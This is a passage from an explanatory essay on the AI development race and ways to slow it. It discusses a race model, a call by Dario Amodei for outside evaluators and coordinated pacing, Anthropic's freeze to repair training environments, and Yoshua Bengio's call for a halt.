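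As in the two-step model, a reform improves the incentives but leaves the earlier designs in place. A team has less reason to avoid the shortcut if its rivals will take it too, because they will then all face the higher price. The price can also fall, for instance if automated researchers like those in Anthropic's experiment make alignment work cheaper. The model is also too bleak in assuming a single race with a single winner, since real companies release many systems and can learn from accidents that are not fatal.

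### Buying time

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower AI race in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

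Slowing down makes AI safer only if people can use the extra time for alignment work that would otherwise come too late. Anthropic's freeze in the spring, which it used to repair faulty training environments, suggests that they sometimes can. But if the underlying design is the problem, companies would have to use the time to develop a different one, and a pause spent refining current methods would help much less.

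Coordination on pace matters most in the race model. A single company can more easily accept outside evaluators, since they needn't slow it down much. But judging by the model, evaluators should take some care over what they publish, because detailed reports on who is ahead might make the race more dangerous. Reports on safety practices could reassure rivals.

Bengio wants to go further and have companies stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He is also building a competing design at LawZero that is years behind, so a halt would help it catch up. That gives him an interest in a halt, but it is also a good reason for one if his design works, because customers could then choose between an agent and a finished alternative.
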